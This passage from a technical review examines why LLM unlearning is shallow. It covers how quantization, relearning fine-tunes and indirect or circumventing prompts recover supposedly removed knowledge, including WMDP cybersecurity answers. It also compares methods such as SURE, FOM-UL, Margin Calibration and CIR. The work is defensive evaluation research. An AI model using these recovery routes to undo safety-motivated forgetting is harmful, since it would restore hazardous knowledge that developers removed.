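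Suppose the weights in a layer run from −0.1 to 0.1, a range of 0.2, and unlearning raises one of them by 0.0005. With N bits, the gap between stored values is the range divided by 2^N:

4 bits: 0.2 / 16 = 0.0125

8 bits: 0.2 / 256 ≈ 0.00078

If a weight moves from 0.0300 to 0.0305, quantizing to 4 bits erases the change because all values between 0.0250 and 0.0375 are stored as the same number. At 8 bits, the weight crosses a boundary at about 0.03047, so its stored value changes from about 0.0301 to 0.0309.

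A small update can still cross a boundary at 4 bits if the weight starts close enough to one. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, the chance of crossing is 0.0005/0.0125, or 1 in 25, compared with 16 in 25 at 8 bits. Each 4-bit weight that crosses jumps by 0.0125, which is 25 times the intended update, so the average movement is still 0.0005. Rounding destroys the pattern of the edit, because 24 weights in 25 round to the same value as before the edit and the other moves much too far. The share of weights that round back is therefore not enough by itself to determine how much of the edit's effect is lost.

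*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured how much the weights of a Llama-2-7B model changed after gradient ascent with cross-entropy on the MUSE news data. The weights changed by 0.00003 on average, and 83 percent did not change at all. With a single quantization range for each weight matrix, 99.94 percent of weights had the same 4-bit value as in the original model.

However, size alone does not explain everything. In the same measurements, 99.0 percent of weights had the same value at 8 bits, but Zhang and colleagues found that forgetting survives 8-bit quantization. The difference would have to come from the remaining one percent, or from the measurements and the tests using different rounding schemes. The original model also learned the articles through small updates, at a learning rate of 0.00001 over five epochs, though it took more steps because that fine-tuning also covered the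 retain set. At 4 bits, it still recites far more than the retrained reference, 34.2 against 18.5.

Mishra and Mehreen also report an edit that removed nearly all the measured utility, yet rounding reversed much of it. Ascent with cross-entropy reduced the model's retain-set score from 53.9 to 0.7 at 16 bits. After rounding to 4 bits, the score was 49.0 and recitation had risen from 0 to 24.4. The third premise holds that deeper edits reduce utility more, but a larger utility loss does not imply a deeper edit, so a practitioner who accepts a larger loss may get no extra depth.

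### Larger updates and a rival explanation

If small updates cause the recovery, larger ones should prevent it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method called SURE, which raises the learning rate tenfold and updates only the parts of the network with the largest forget-set gradients. The results below are for the Harry Potter books after quantization to 4 bits.

| Method | Recitation, standard → SURE | Utility, standard → SURE |
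|---|---|---|
| Ascent + cross-entropy | 17.9 → 0.0 | 51.9 → 46.2 |
| Ascent + KL | 75.6 → 16.4 | 51.3 → 35.5 |
| NPO + cross-entropy | 66.0 → 0.0 | 53.2 → 43.2 |
| NPO + KL | 70.9 → 16.1 | 50.4 → 34.9 |

This is the best evidence here that more durable edits exist and that they tend to reduce utility more. The utility comparison somewhat overstates this loss, because the standard models regain some utility when rounding undoes the unlearning. At full precision, the change in utility under SURE ranged from a 5-point gain to an 11-point loss. Retain-set questions can also miss damage elsewhere. With ascent and cross-entropy, SURE raised the retain-set score at full precision, but the score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

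The experiment does not isolate the effect of stopping early. SURE changed the learning rate, the choice of weights and, in most cases, the strength of the retain term, and nobody compared shorter and longer runs of the same method. The experiment supports the weaker version of the missing premise, that practitioners' usual settings exclude more durable edits.

Mishra and Mehreen tried to obtain larger changes by penalizing the unlearned model whenever its logits on forget-set text are too close to the original model's. They conclude that the penalty makes forgetting more robust, but their news results give little support for this. Recitation at 4 bits was 24.4 without the penalty and ranged from 24.2 to 37.0 across ten settings of it. The original model scored 36.2.

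More recently, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argued in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region of the loss surface where forgetting holds, so even a small change to the weights moves it out. They plotted the losses around an unlearned model along two random directions and found that the forget loss changed much more sharply than the retain loss. Their remedy simulates rounding on the most sensitive weights during training and updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting.

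For ascent with a KL term on the news task, this reduced 4-bit recitation from 33.8 to 22.2, with utility at 38.9. SURE had lower recitation (19.3) but also lower utility (32.5). If sharpness is the cause, an edit could become more durable without becoming larger, and more steps of the same training might not help. Selection could still play a part, since an ordinary forget metric cannot distinguish a narrow region from a wide one. But the tests don't separate the two explanations, because the remedy also restricts which layers change and the learning rate varied between runs.

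Wang and colleagues give different figures for the same basic failure. On the news task, the models keep 13 percent of the original's knowledge at full precision and 54 percent at 4 bits. Their baseline scores match those in the 2024 paper, so this is not an independent replication. In the table above, recitation for the four methods with a retain term averages 7.8 at full precision and 31.5 at 4 bits. Dividing both by the original's full-precision score of 58.4 gives 13 and 54 percent. But quantization makes even the original model recite less, and dividing 31.5 by its 4-bit score of 34.2 gives 92 percent. The choice of denominator therefore accounts for much of the gap between the published figures. Mishra and Mehreen's run comes closer to a replication, and its recitation score of 24.4 for ascent with cross-entropy is near the earlier 25.0.

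### ShadowBench

Indirect questions can also expose content that an ordinary forget metric misses, without changing the model as quantization does. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3, to forget Elon Musk, using 300 question-and-answer pairs that name him. They then gave the models questions that describe a person without naming them, and the models had to pick another fact about the same person from four options. One question describes the founder of the Boring Company, and the correct option mentions his part in starting SolarCity.

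Maharjan and Liu are unusually explicit about how they selected a checkpoint. They considered learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00005, trained for up to three epochs, and saved a checkpoint after each. To pass, a checkpoint had to stop producing Musk's name in answer to direct questions, write coherently, and keep its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) below about 100 on general text. The original models scored about 5. Of the checkpoints that passed, the two say they kept the one with the highest perplexity on the forget set.

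This rule selects the model with the strongest forgetting within a utility limit, like the alternative rule in the invented example and unlike the rule in the fourth premise. It should therefore favor deeper edits if the forget metric can detect them. The table shows how the selected models did on questions that the original models had answered correctly.

| Model and method | Correct about Musk | Musk named in reasoning | Correct about similar people | General perplexity |
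|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, ascent | 58.4% | 93.5% | 76.8% | 13.1 |
| Qwen3, ascent + KL | 68.8% | 89.6% | 73.7% | 11.6 |
| Qwen3, NPO + KL | 64.9% | 92.2% | 75.8% | 34.2 |
| Llama 3, ascent | 38.9% | 0% | 48.4% | 57.5 |
| Llama 3, ascent + KL | 40.0% | 2.5% | 52.0% | 27.2 |
| Llama 3, NPO + KL | 35.0% | 36.4% | 36.5% | 82.3 |

The Qwen3 models named Musk in about nine of ten reasoning traces. Naming the person also helped Qwen3 answer. When Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions it had answered correctly and told it not to mention the person, its accuracy fell from 100 to 63 percent. The Llama models leaked the name less often, but they had lost about half or more of their accuracy on similar people. Under NPO, Llama did almost equally badly on Musk and on the others, which is general damage more than selective forgetting.

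Some of the Qwen3 edits barely passed an ordinary forget metric. Under plain gradient ascent, perplexity on the forget set rose from 2.5 to 128, but the overlap between the model's direct answers and the true ones fell only from 0.311 to 0.272. NPO cut this overlap to 0.112, but it also cut overlap on the retain set from 0.272 to 0.102. So the leakage partly reflects weak or unselective forgetting that the selection criteria allowed.

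The published grid also shows that the criteria did not always select the strongest edit. If perplexity were the only measure, the last criterion would pick only two of the six selected checkpoints. The checks for Musk's name and for coherent writing may explain the other four. For ascent with a KL term on Qwen3, the selected checkpoint came from the second epoch and had a forget-set perplexity of 70. By the third epoch, forget-set perplexity had reached 4,472 and general perplexity had risen only from 11.6 to 13.7, but retain-set perplexity had risen from 19 to 121.

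Maharjan and Liu report that leakage stayed near 100 percent during training and fell only when the model collapsed, for example in the third epoch of ascent with a KL term. If this is the same run, selection passed over a checkpoint with less leakage, as in outcome A. But the edit at that later checkpoint was not necessarily deeper, because a model too damaged to identify people from descriptions would also stop naming Musk. Nobody tested whether his name came back after relearning.

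The pattern differed for less famous people. Maharjan and Liu repeated the Qwen3 test with NPO on well-known and obscure figures in technology, tennis and acting. The models named the well-known figures in 74 to 92 percent of reasoning traces. They never named the obscure ones, yet still answered 60 to 90 percent of the indirect questions about them correctly. Those edits would pass a selection rule that only checked for the name.

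### Layer-selective unlearning

One recent method keeps the edit small on purpose. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, describe FOM-UL, which changes only a few layers of the network. It scores each layer ℓ by comparing the size of its forget-set gradient with the size of its retain-set gradient:

score(ℓ) = ‖g_f(ℓ)‖ / (‖g_r(ℓ)‖ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means that changing the layer should affect the forget set strongly and the retain set weakly. FOM-UL starts with the highest-scoring layers, trains them and checks the forget metric. If the model has not forgotten enough, the method adds the next layer and trains again. It stops widening the edit once the model passes, so it follows the fourth premise by design, except that it adds layers where other methods add steps.

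Ranjan and colleagues varied the number of layers on TOFU with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores below are converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Layers updated | Recitation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 29.0 |
| 1 | 23.5 | 28.5 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 28.9 |
| 4 | 14.2 | 29.1 |
| 8 | 13.0 | 29.0 |
| 12 | 12.8 | 28.0 |
| 4, early layers only | 48.0 | 20.5 |

With a threshold of 15, the method would stop at four layers. Going on to eight would lower recitation by only 1.2 points and leave utility almost unchanged. Stopping at four would be the right choice unless eight layers gave a deeper edit, in which case the threshold would rule out that edit even though it would barely change utility. Ranjan and colleagues did not test recovery at each number of layers or fine-tune any of the unlearned models to see whether the content returned, so it is unknown how well FOM-UL withstands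 relearning.

They did test other routes to recovery, using the version of FOM-UL that chooses its own layers. Its recitation score rose from 12.4 at full precision to 20.4 at 8 bits and 24.4 at 4 bits, so quantization brought some content back. The score for NPO with cross-entropy rose more, from 20.6 to 36.8. SURE with NPO reached 24.2, about the same as FOM-UL, but had lower utility. Prompts designed to get around the unlearning recovered the forgotten answer 11.6 percent of the time from FOM-UL, compared with 16.5 percent from SURE with NPO and 28.4 percent from NPO with cross-entropy.

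On these tests, the method designed to make a small edit usually did better than methods that change the whole network, and never did worse. One reason may be that it concentrates the changes. Ranjan and colleagues estimate that 5.6 percent of the weights FOM-UL updated moved far enough to matter at 4 bits, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 percent for ascent and NPO with cross-entropy. These percentages cover only the updated weights, so if FOM-UL updated less than an eighth of the network, fewer weights in total moved that far than under ascent. An edit can touch few layers and still change each weight a lot, so a rule that keeps the narrowest passing edit may not keep the one that is easiest to reverse.

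## The view that the training objective sets the depth

The case against stopping rules fails if training longer would not deepen the edit, and Yin and colleagues argue that it would not. In their account, the forget and retain terms balance while the model still favors the forgotten answers too much, and further training does not change this, as in outcome B of the invented example.

### The margin cliff

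Their measure is the answer margin:

margin = log p(correct token) − log p(strongest rival)

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong token 0.5, the margin is log(0.02/0.5), or about −3.2. The margin is positive when the correct token is more likely than any other.

Yin and colleagues measure the margin at the token in each answer where the model is least certain, because most tokens are easy continuations that even the retrained reference predicts confidently. They average these margins over the forget-set questions and subtract the reference's average to get the gap. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model on Forget10, the reference averages −4.01, so a model averaging −3.2 would have a gap of about +0.8. The least certain token can differ between the two models, so the gap does not always compare margins at the same token.

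They measured 14 methods at three model sizes and found a positive gap in 41 of 42 cases, which they call the margin cliff. The table shows seven of the methods. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model, and CRNPO is one of seven variants meant to make NPO more robust. UNDIAL trains the model toward a flattened copy of its earlier predictions, and JensUn trains it toward a fixed refusal.

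| Model | Margin at 1B | Margin at 3B | Margin at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | −4.01 | −4.17 | −4.93 |
| GradDiff | −2.33 | −1.55 | −5.42 |
| RMU | −1.22 | −1.66 | −3.62 |
| NPO | −2.03 | −1.64 | −2.36 |
| SimNPO | −0.59 | −0.33 | +0.50 |
| CRNPO | −0.26 | +0.36 | +2.49 |
| UNDIAL | −0.14 | +0.21 | +0.47 |
| JensUn | −0.56 | −0.10 | +0.28 |

GradDiff at 8 billion parameters was the only model below its reference, and it had lost nearly all its utility. Yin and colleagues describe the other margins as a narrow band. That description fits the smallest model size better than the largest. All 14 margins at the smallest size lie within 2.2 of one another, while those at the largest span about 6 even without GradDiff.

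The count of 41 also makes the evidence look more varied than it is. Eight of the 14 methods are NPO or its hardened variants, and some models had hardly forgotten anything. At the smallest size, CRNPO still averaged 0.890 on the four forget metrics and JensUn 0.708, compared with 0.296 for NPO. Models that forgot so little could lie above the reference for that reason alone.

The gap helps predict recovery. Its rank correlation with overlap after relearning was 0.91, 0.89 and 0.78 at the three sizes. Those figures pool the 14 models with versions treated with the remedy described below, which lowers both quantities. Among the 14 untreated models at the smallest size, the rank correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.60.

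The pattern is much weaker on the MUSE news articles. Eleven of 13 methods finished within 1.1 of the reference's margin. PDU, which treats retention as a constraint, had the largest gap, finishing 5.9 above the reference's margin. Yet it recovered the least text after relearning.

### A fading push against a steady pull

The explanation starts with token-saturating losses, Yin and colleagues' term for losses whose gradient with respect to a token's logit approaches zero as the token's probability does. NPO is one, because its weight on an answer shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, and JensUn is another.

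The retain term opposes forgetting because the forget and retain sets share vocabulary and phrasing. On Forget10, about 44 percent of the distinct two-word sequences in the forget set also occur in the retain set. Lowering the probability of a forgotten answer therefore tends to disturb predictions that the model needs for retained text, which raises the retain loss. This effect does not weaken just because the forgotten token has become unlikely.

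Suppose, to simplify, that the forget term pushes a token's logit down with a force equal to the token's probability, and the retain term pushes it up with a constant force of 0.02.

1. At a probability of 0.9, the downward push is 45 times as strong as the upward one, so the probability falls quickly.
2. At 0.1, it is only five times as strong, and the fall slows.
3. At 0.02, the two forces cancel.

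If the strongest rival has a probability of 0.5, the token settles at the margin of −3.2 computed above, and another hundred epochs would not move it. Yin and colleagues therefore conclude that longer training is no substitute for a different loss.

In this example, halving the retain force would move the balance to a probability of 0.01 and a margin of −3.9. Yin and colleagues likewise assume that the end point can only rise as the retain term gets more weight. But practitioners choose that weight, usually with utility in mind. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), the benchmarking framework that supplied the TOFU models for the margin study, allows each method 27 tuning trials and selects by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility scores, without a relearning test. Even if the number of epochs made no difference, selection could still favor a retain weight that produces a shallow edit.

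### What the theorem assumes

The theorem behind the margin cliff rests on a simple inequality. If the correct token has probability p, its strongest rival can have at most 1 − p, so

margin ≥ log( p / (1 − p) )

For p = 0.02, the right-hand side is about −3.9, which is below the actual margin of −3.2. Yin and colleagues then assume that the retain term keeps the average of this right-hand side above some floor wherever training converges. If that floor is higher than the reference's margin, the model's margin must also be higher than the reference's.

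The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed floor. The balance of forces makes a floor plausible for token-saturating losses but does not determine its height. Yin and colleagues assume the floor outright for GradDiff, RMU, PDU and UNDIAL, whose push does not fade to zero as the token's probability does.

GradDiff is the hardest case because its push on a forgotten token stays near full strength, so the retain term can stop it only by becoming equally strong. In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) prove that if plain ascent drives the loss toward infinity, the weights or gradients of a network's final layer grow without limit. They also observe excessive weight growth in GradDiff runs that used LoRA. A run whose weights keep growing has not settled, so a theorem about settled models would not apply to it.

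Yin and colleagues support the assumption by measuring the right-hand side of the inequality on their finished models. That side exceeded the reference's margin in 34 of 42 cases, which guarantees a positive gap in those cases. But the same measurement gives the margin itself, so the guarantee adds little to the 41 positive gaps already observed. Neither count shows where a model would have ended up after more training.

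Many unlearning runs probably stop before they converge. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) runs most methods for ten epochs, or about 250 updates on Forget10 at the stated batch size. It stops gradient ascent after 1 to 2.5 epochs because a full run would destroy utility.

Ten epochs may not be enough for an unlearning run to settle, since a moderate change in learning rate can still greatly change the result. Luong and Chen (2026) ran six methods for ten epochs on Forget05 at five learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.00005 in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*. On the membership-inference score described earlier (close to −100 for the original model, 0 for the reference), NPO went from −100 at the lowest rate to +52, and a reweighted form of gradient ascent went from −100 to +54. Only SimNPO never reached the reference score.

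On this measure, runs with the same loss could end almost anywhere between no forgetting and more forgetting than the reference. But membership inference uses the whole answer, so a model could show more forgetting than the reference on that test and still have a higher margin at its least certain token. Luong and Chen also varied the learning rate but not the number of epochs. Their result is evidence against the idea that ordinary runs have already settled, but it doesn't show what happens in runs that do settle.

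Plain gradient ascent has no retain term to stop it, and in Yin and colleagues' test it ended with a margin about 71 below the reference's. More steps can therefore push a model past the cliff if the loss keeps driving it that way, but the model in this test had collapsed.

### Doubling the number of steps

Running the same methods for longer and then relearning the forgotten text would test the claim directly. Yin and colleagues do not report this test for any of their 14 methods, in the main results or the appendices. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025), which introduces JensUn, reports the closest outside test.

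The experiments trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to forget 100 facts about little-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars, using either 200 or 400 training steps, then fine-tuned it on unrelated text or on the retain set. A fact counted as remembered if the model gave it in answer to any of several versions of the question. KL-Div in the table trains toward a refusal, as JensUn does, but measures the distance from that refusal differently. The win rate compares the unlearned model's general answers with the original's, and 0.5 means they are equally good.

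| Method | Win rate, 200 → 400 steps | Facts remembered, 200 → 400 steps | After unrelated fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.22 → 0.15 | 2% → 1% | 51% → 48% | 53% → 53% |
| RMU | 0.37 → 0.36 | 12% → 11% | 14% → 14% | 24% → 23% |
| KL-Div | 0.36 → 0.38 | 1% → 2% | 40% → 43% | 51% → 51% |
| JensUn | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0% → 1% | 3% → 3% | 23% → 3% |

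For the first three methods, doubling the steps hardly changed recovery, as Yin and colleagues would predict. The choice of loss made a large difference. After 400 steps and fine-tuning on the retain set, the model recalled 51 percent of the facts under KL-Div and 3 percent under JensUn, although both losses train it to refuse.

JensUn fits this view less well. Its loss is token-saturating, yet doubling the steps from 200 to 400 cut recovery from 23 to 3 percent, with no loss in win rate. One possible reason is that it starts slowly. Singh and colleagues show that its gradient is close to zero while the refusal is still unlikely, which is when the KL gradient is largest. The model may not have settled after 200 steps, even though its forget score was already 0 percent. If so, the theorem still holds, but a practitioner watching the forget score would have stopped 200 steps too early. This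 is outcome A from the invented example, and the deeper edit did not reduce measured utility.

This test was milder than fine-tuning on 20 forget-set examples because its relearning data contained none of the forgotten facts. Singh and colleagues also tried a harsher version on JensUn, fine-tuning the model on the forgotten facts from two of the five topics. It correctly answered 5 percent of the questions on the other three topics after 200 relearning steps, and 15 percent after 1,000.

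JensUn did much worse in Yin and colleagues' comparison on TOFU, where it had barely made the model forget the fictional authors before relearning began. The two experiments used different models and data, so they don't show which detail mattered, but the loss alone evidently did not determine the outcome.

### Margin Calibration

If the trouble is a push that fades too soon, the remedy is one that lasts until the model reaches the reference. Yin and colleagues add such a push in Margin Calibration, a short round of extra training for a model that has already undergone unlearning. Let g be the model's margin at a token minus the reference's margin at the same token. The new forget term averages the following loss over all answer tokens:

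hinge(g) = (1/κ) · log(1 + e^(κg))

This is a smoothed hinge, nearly flat when g is well below zero and nearly straight when g is well above it. Its slope is 1/(1 + e^(−κg)), which depends on the margin gap instead of the token's probability. With κ = 5, the paper's setting, the slope at a gap of 0.8 is 0.98, so the token stuck at a probability of 0.02 in the earlier example would still get almost the full push. At a gap of zero the slope is 0.5, and at −1 it is below 0.01.

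The extra training lasts 80 steps, each on a single example, and updates only LoRA matrices. The training objective still includes the original method's loss, along with the hinge. A KL term on ordinary instructions, with a weight of 0.05, keeps the model close to the reference on unrelated requests.

Yin and colleagues then repeated their 20-example relearning test on the one-billion-parameter models. Adding Margin Calibration to the 14 methods lowered mean overlap with the true answers, measured by ROUGE-L, from 0.41 to 0.18, and every method improved. Results also improved in every comparison on other model sizes, forget sets and the MUSE news task, 97 in all. Even with 100 relearning examples, no one-billion-parameter model with Margin Calibration scored above 0.33.

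Mean TOFU utility fell sharply, from 0.27 to 0.11, when the same evaluation code scored both sets of models. The headline comparison, 0.44 to 0.11, mixes two evaluators and overstates the loss. General knowledge declined less in larger models. At 8 billion parameters, 11 of 14 treated models stayed within about 0.03 of their previous MMLU accuracy, but JensUn fell from 0.669 to 0.235, slightly below chance.

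Some of the low recovery scores may therefore reflect damage to the model. After Margin Calibration, the RMU model had a utility of zero. It scored 0.029 after relearning on 20 examples and 0.026 after 50, but 0.320 after 100, as one might expect if a broken model had relearned how to write.

ROUGE-L also gives credit for the form of an answer. One true answer in the forget set is "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa," and a fluent answer with the wrong name would still match five of its seven words. An average of 0.18 suggests that many treated models were not producing wrong answers of this kind. The remedy appears to achieve less when some utility survives, as with NPO, whose score after relearning fell from 0.348 to 0.246 with a final utility of 0.211.

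Practitioners have no reference to supply the hinge's target margins, so Yin and colleagues also tested a version that takes the margins from the original model. This version also replaces the KL term with a second hinge that protects margins on the retain set. Its mean score after relearning was 0.20, almost as low as with the reference, but mean utility dropped further, to 0.07.

This variant raises a problem for Yin and colleagues' account. An unlearned model's margins are already below the original's, so the forget hinge is largely inactive. They acknowledge that the pressure to forget then comes from the method's own loss, which is still active. Yet GradDiff's score after relearning fell from 0.429 to 0.036, and JensUn's from 0.447 to 0.026. The score for NPO, whose pressure to forget fades, fell only from 0.348 to 0.278. More training with the old forget loss seems to have deepened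 some edits considerably once something else protected the retain set. This is not a clean test of training length, because the retain protection also changed and the models lost utility.

GradDiff's own ascent term also accounted for much of the effect in the standard version. With that term, Margin Calibration lowered the score after relearning to 0.158. When Yin and colleagues turned the term off and kept the hinge on, the score was 0.296.

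### Stopping Margin Calibration early

Because Margin Calibration reduces utility so much, Yin and colleagues tested whether a shorter run would preserve more of it. They tried 20 and 40 steps, and also a rule that ended training once the margin was a set distance below the reference's. In separate runs, they gave the KL term more weight. Each cell below gives utility, then ROUGE-L after relearning on 20 examples. Higher utility and lower ROUGE-L are better.

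| Setting | GradDiff | NPO | SimNPO | UNDIAL | CRNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.000 / 0.201 | 0.138 / 0.293 | 0.005 / 0.239 | 0.151 / 0.374 | 0.023 / 0.241 |
| 40 steps | 0.000 / 0.029 | 0.130 / 0.279 | 0.032 / 0.035 | 0.229 / 0.311 | 0.058 / 0.234 |
| 80 steps (default) | 0.109 / 0.158 | 0.211 / 0.246 | 0.179 / 0.025 | 0.207 / 0.282 | 0.040 / 0.206 |
| Stop 2 below | 0.000 / 0.222 | 0.183 / 0.271 | 0.079 / 0.191 | 0.233 / 0.292 | 0.076 / 0.212 |
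| Stop 5 below | 0.000 / 0.272 | 0.236 / 0.269 | 0.002 / 0.216 | 0.197 / 0.262 | 0.091 / 0.223 |
| Stop 10 below | 0.000 / 0.102 | 0.212 / 0.257 | 0.010 / 0.221 | 0.232 / 0.275 | 0.042 / 0.217 |
| KL weight 0.2 | 0.221 / 0.049 | 0.198 / 0.282 | 0.163 / 0.187 | 0.198 / 0.286 | 0.092 / 0.172 |
| KL weight 0.5 | 0.105 / 0.027 | 0.242 / 0.286 | 0.085 / 0.015 | 0.222 / 0.270 | 0.100 / 0.216 |

All five GradDiff runs that stopped early had a utility of zero. Yin and colleagues infer that the damage comes from pressure on the wrong tokens, including wording that the forget and retain sets share, rather than from training for too long. The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that utility collapses within the first 20 steps and partly recovers between steps 40 and 80, so the early-stopped runs ended when utility was lowest. GradDiff's utility fell and recovered in a similar way in the original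 TOFU runs.

For all five methods, 80 steps gave higher utility and less recovery than 20, so stopping early would have produced a shallower edit and a less useful model. However, differences of a few hundredths may be noise. The default CRNPO run finished only 0.9 below the reference, so the rules for stopping at 5 or 10 below may never have triggered. If so, those two runs had the same training, yet their utility was 0.091 and 0.042.

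Stopping early had not helped GradDiff, but raising the KL weight to 0.2 doubled its utility to 0.221 and lowered its score after relearning to 0.049. The same change raised SimNPO's score after relearning from 0.025 to 0.187, so Yin and colleagues kept 0.05 as the default and suggest the higher weight only for some methods.

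## The view that later updates are the reversible ones

If Yin and colleagues are right, training past a certain point does not change the depth of an edit. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) goes further, and claims that relearning restores only what a model forgets after its utility starts to fall. If so, a strict utility limit would keep the durable part of an edit, and common limits would be too loose. This reverses the third premise of the selection argument, that deeper edits reduce utility more.

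### Fifty runs split at 0.1 percent

Sondej and Yang trained Llama-3.1-8B to forget answers from WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. They divided each of 50 runs into two phases, before and after the loss on the retain set passed 100.1 percent of its starting value. After each run, they fine-tuned the model on other cybersecurity facts until its accuracy on the tested questions stopped recovering. Accuracy returned at most to its level at the end of the first phase.

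Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy starts at 58 percent, falls to 40 by the time the retain loss crosses the utility limit, and reaches 27 by the end of the run. Relearning might then bring it back to 38, recovering 11 of the 13 points lost after the limit but none of the 18 lost before it. A practitioner who stopped at the limit would have had nearly the same accuracy after relearning and a less damaged model.

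The limit is very strict. If the retain loss starts at 2.5, it can rise by only 0.0025, which lowers the probability of a typical token by 0.25%.

Sondej and Yang found the 0.1 percent figure by trial and error, as the highest threshold at which the pattern held. Some threshold will nearly always fit, because at a threshold of zero the claim is only that relearning does not lift accuracy above its starting value. The claim becomes more demanding as the threshold rises and accuracy at the threshold falls. So the finding depends on how much a model can forget before it reaches the threshold. Testing whether 0.1 percent is the right figure for another model or forget set would require runs that were not used to choose it.

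The 50 runs differed in loss, learning rate and other settings, and some had no retain term, but all used a version of CIR, the method the paper introduces. None was ordinary gradient ascent or NPO.

### Rereading Deeb and Roger

Sondej and Yang use the two phases to explain an earlier result. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) wanted a relearning test that could not teach the model the answers again. They collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them at random into two groups, T and V. They unlearned both groups, retrained the model on T and tested it on V. Since T carries almost no information about V, a model that answers V correctly must still have had those answers in its weights.

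Each test used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for scoring. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and scoring used multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not pass by suppressing a single format. Deeb and Roger tried GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that cost at most 5 percent of the model's retain-set accuracy. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

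For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88 percent with every method. Guessing earns 25 percent on these questions, so even complete removal should leave the rate above zero. If the original model scored 65 percent, that rate would be about 38 percent, and a rate of 88 percent would mean that about four fifths of the accuracy above chance had survived.

Sondej and Yang attribute this near-total recovery to Deeb and Roger's 5 percent allowance in retain loss, which they say lets the runs continue far into the reversible phase. Deeb and Roger actually limited the drop in retain accuracy, so their limit and the 0.1 percent line are not on the same scale.

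Deeb and Roger also tried looser limits, allowing drops of 10, 30 and 100 percent, and ran some methods with no retain term. Retraining still often recovered the facts. In one series of RMU runs on the dates of historical events, accuracy on V after retraining remained high even when unlearning was strong enough to reduce retain accuracy to 25 percent. They concluded that the need to protect other abilities was not what kept these methods from removing information. This agrees with Sondej and Yang's claim that extra disruption adds little depth, and it counts against the idea that practitioners reject deeper edits because they damage other abilities. It does not show that a stricter limit would have helped.

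When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was below 35 percent for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which makes them easier to undo. The TOFU and MUSE experiments in earlier sections also teach the model the forget set by fine-tuning, so they may overstate how deeply the same methods would edit knowledge from pretraining.

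### Why forgetting Paris disturbs Madrid

A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing the link between France and Paris, losing the concept of a capital, or no longer expecting an answer after "is". Gradient ascent doesn't distinguish between these changes.

Sondej and Yang computed the weight update for unlearning the Paris fact in a one-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The cosine similarity was 0.84, so they describe the Spanish fact as unlearned 84 percent as strongly. The overlap was 54 percent with the German version of the Paris sentence, 16 percent with the Russian one, and about 10 percent or less with facts such as which element diamond contains. These figures compare gradients and do not measure forgetting after a full run. For one small step, though, if the gradients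 have equal length, the loss on Madrid rises 0.84 times as much as the loss on Paris.

A simplified calculation shows how this overlap could make forgetting reversible. Let both gradients have length 1, and split each into a shared part s and a part of its own:

g(Paris) = s + p,  g(Madrid) = s + m

If s, p and m are at right angles to one another, the similarity of 0.84 equals the squared length of s, which leaves 0.16 for p. A step along g(Paris) then gets 84 percent of its effect on Paris from the shared part, s. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on the capitals of Spain and Italy can undo the movement along s without mentioning France, leaving only 16 percent of the forgetting. The shared part acts like the shared switch in the earlier toy model. A step along p alone has about a sixth of the effect on Paris per update, but it doesn't affect Madrid, and training on other capitals doesn't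 reverse it.

CIR tries to keep p and discard s. In a linear layer, the weight update for one token is the outer product of the activation a entering the layer and the gradient g arriving at its output during backpropagation. CIR collects both vectors over the forget set and finds their mean and their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. It treats these common directions as irrelevant to any single fact and removes them:

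a′ = a − (a · u) u

a(filtered) = a′ − Σ (a′ · vᵢ) vᵢ

Here u is the unit vector along the mean activation and the vᵢ are the leading components. The same procedure filters g, and the update uses what remains of both. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, recomputing them after each epoch because they drift. They found that filtering individual weights, the approach behind the disruption masking covered in a later section, prevented less of the damage.

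They paired the filter with a loss that pushes the outputs of the model's MLP layers, where much factual knowledge seems to be stored, toward right angles with their original values. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the outputs are at right angles, so unlike the loss in gradient ascent, it can't keep falling indefinitely.

The method relies on facts being rare. Sondej and Yang expect it to need changes to remove a tendency such as deceptiveness, because the representations behind a tendency may be common in ordinary text.

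### What the baselines did at 0.1 and 3 percent

To compare CIR with GradDiff and Circuit Breakers, Sondej and Yang measured disruption by the loss on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, and stopped each CIR run when that loss had risen by 0.1 percent. Circuit Breakers turns the model's internal activations away from their original directions. Under the same limit, it and GradDiff removed almost no knowledge, lowering accuracy by at most one percentage point. Sondej and Yang therefore raised the limit to 3 percent for both baselines and tuned them again.

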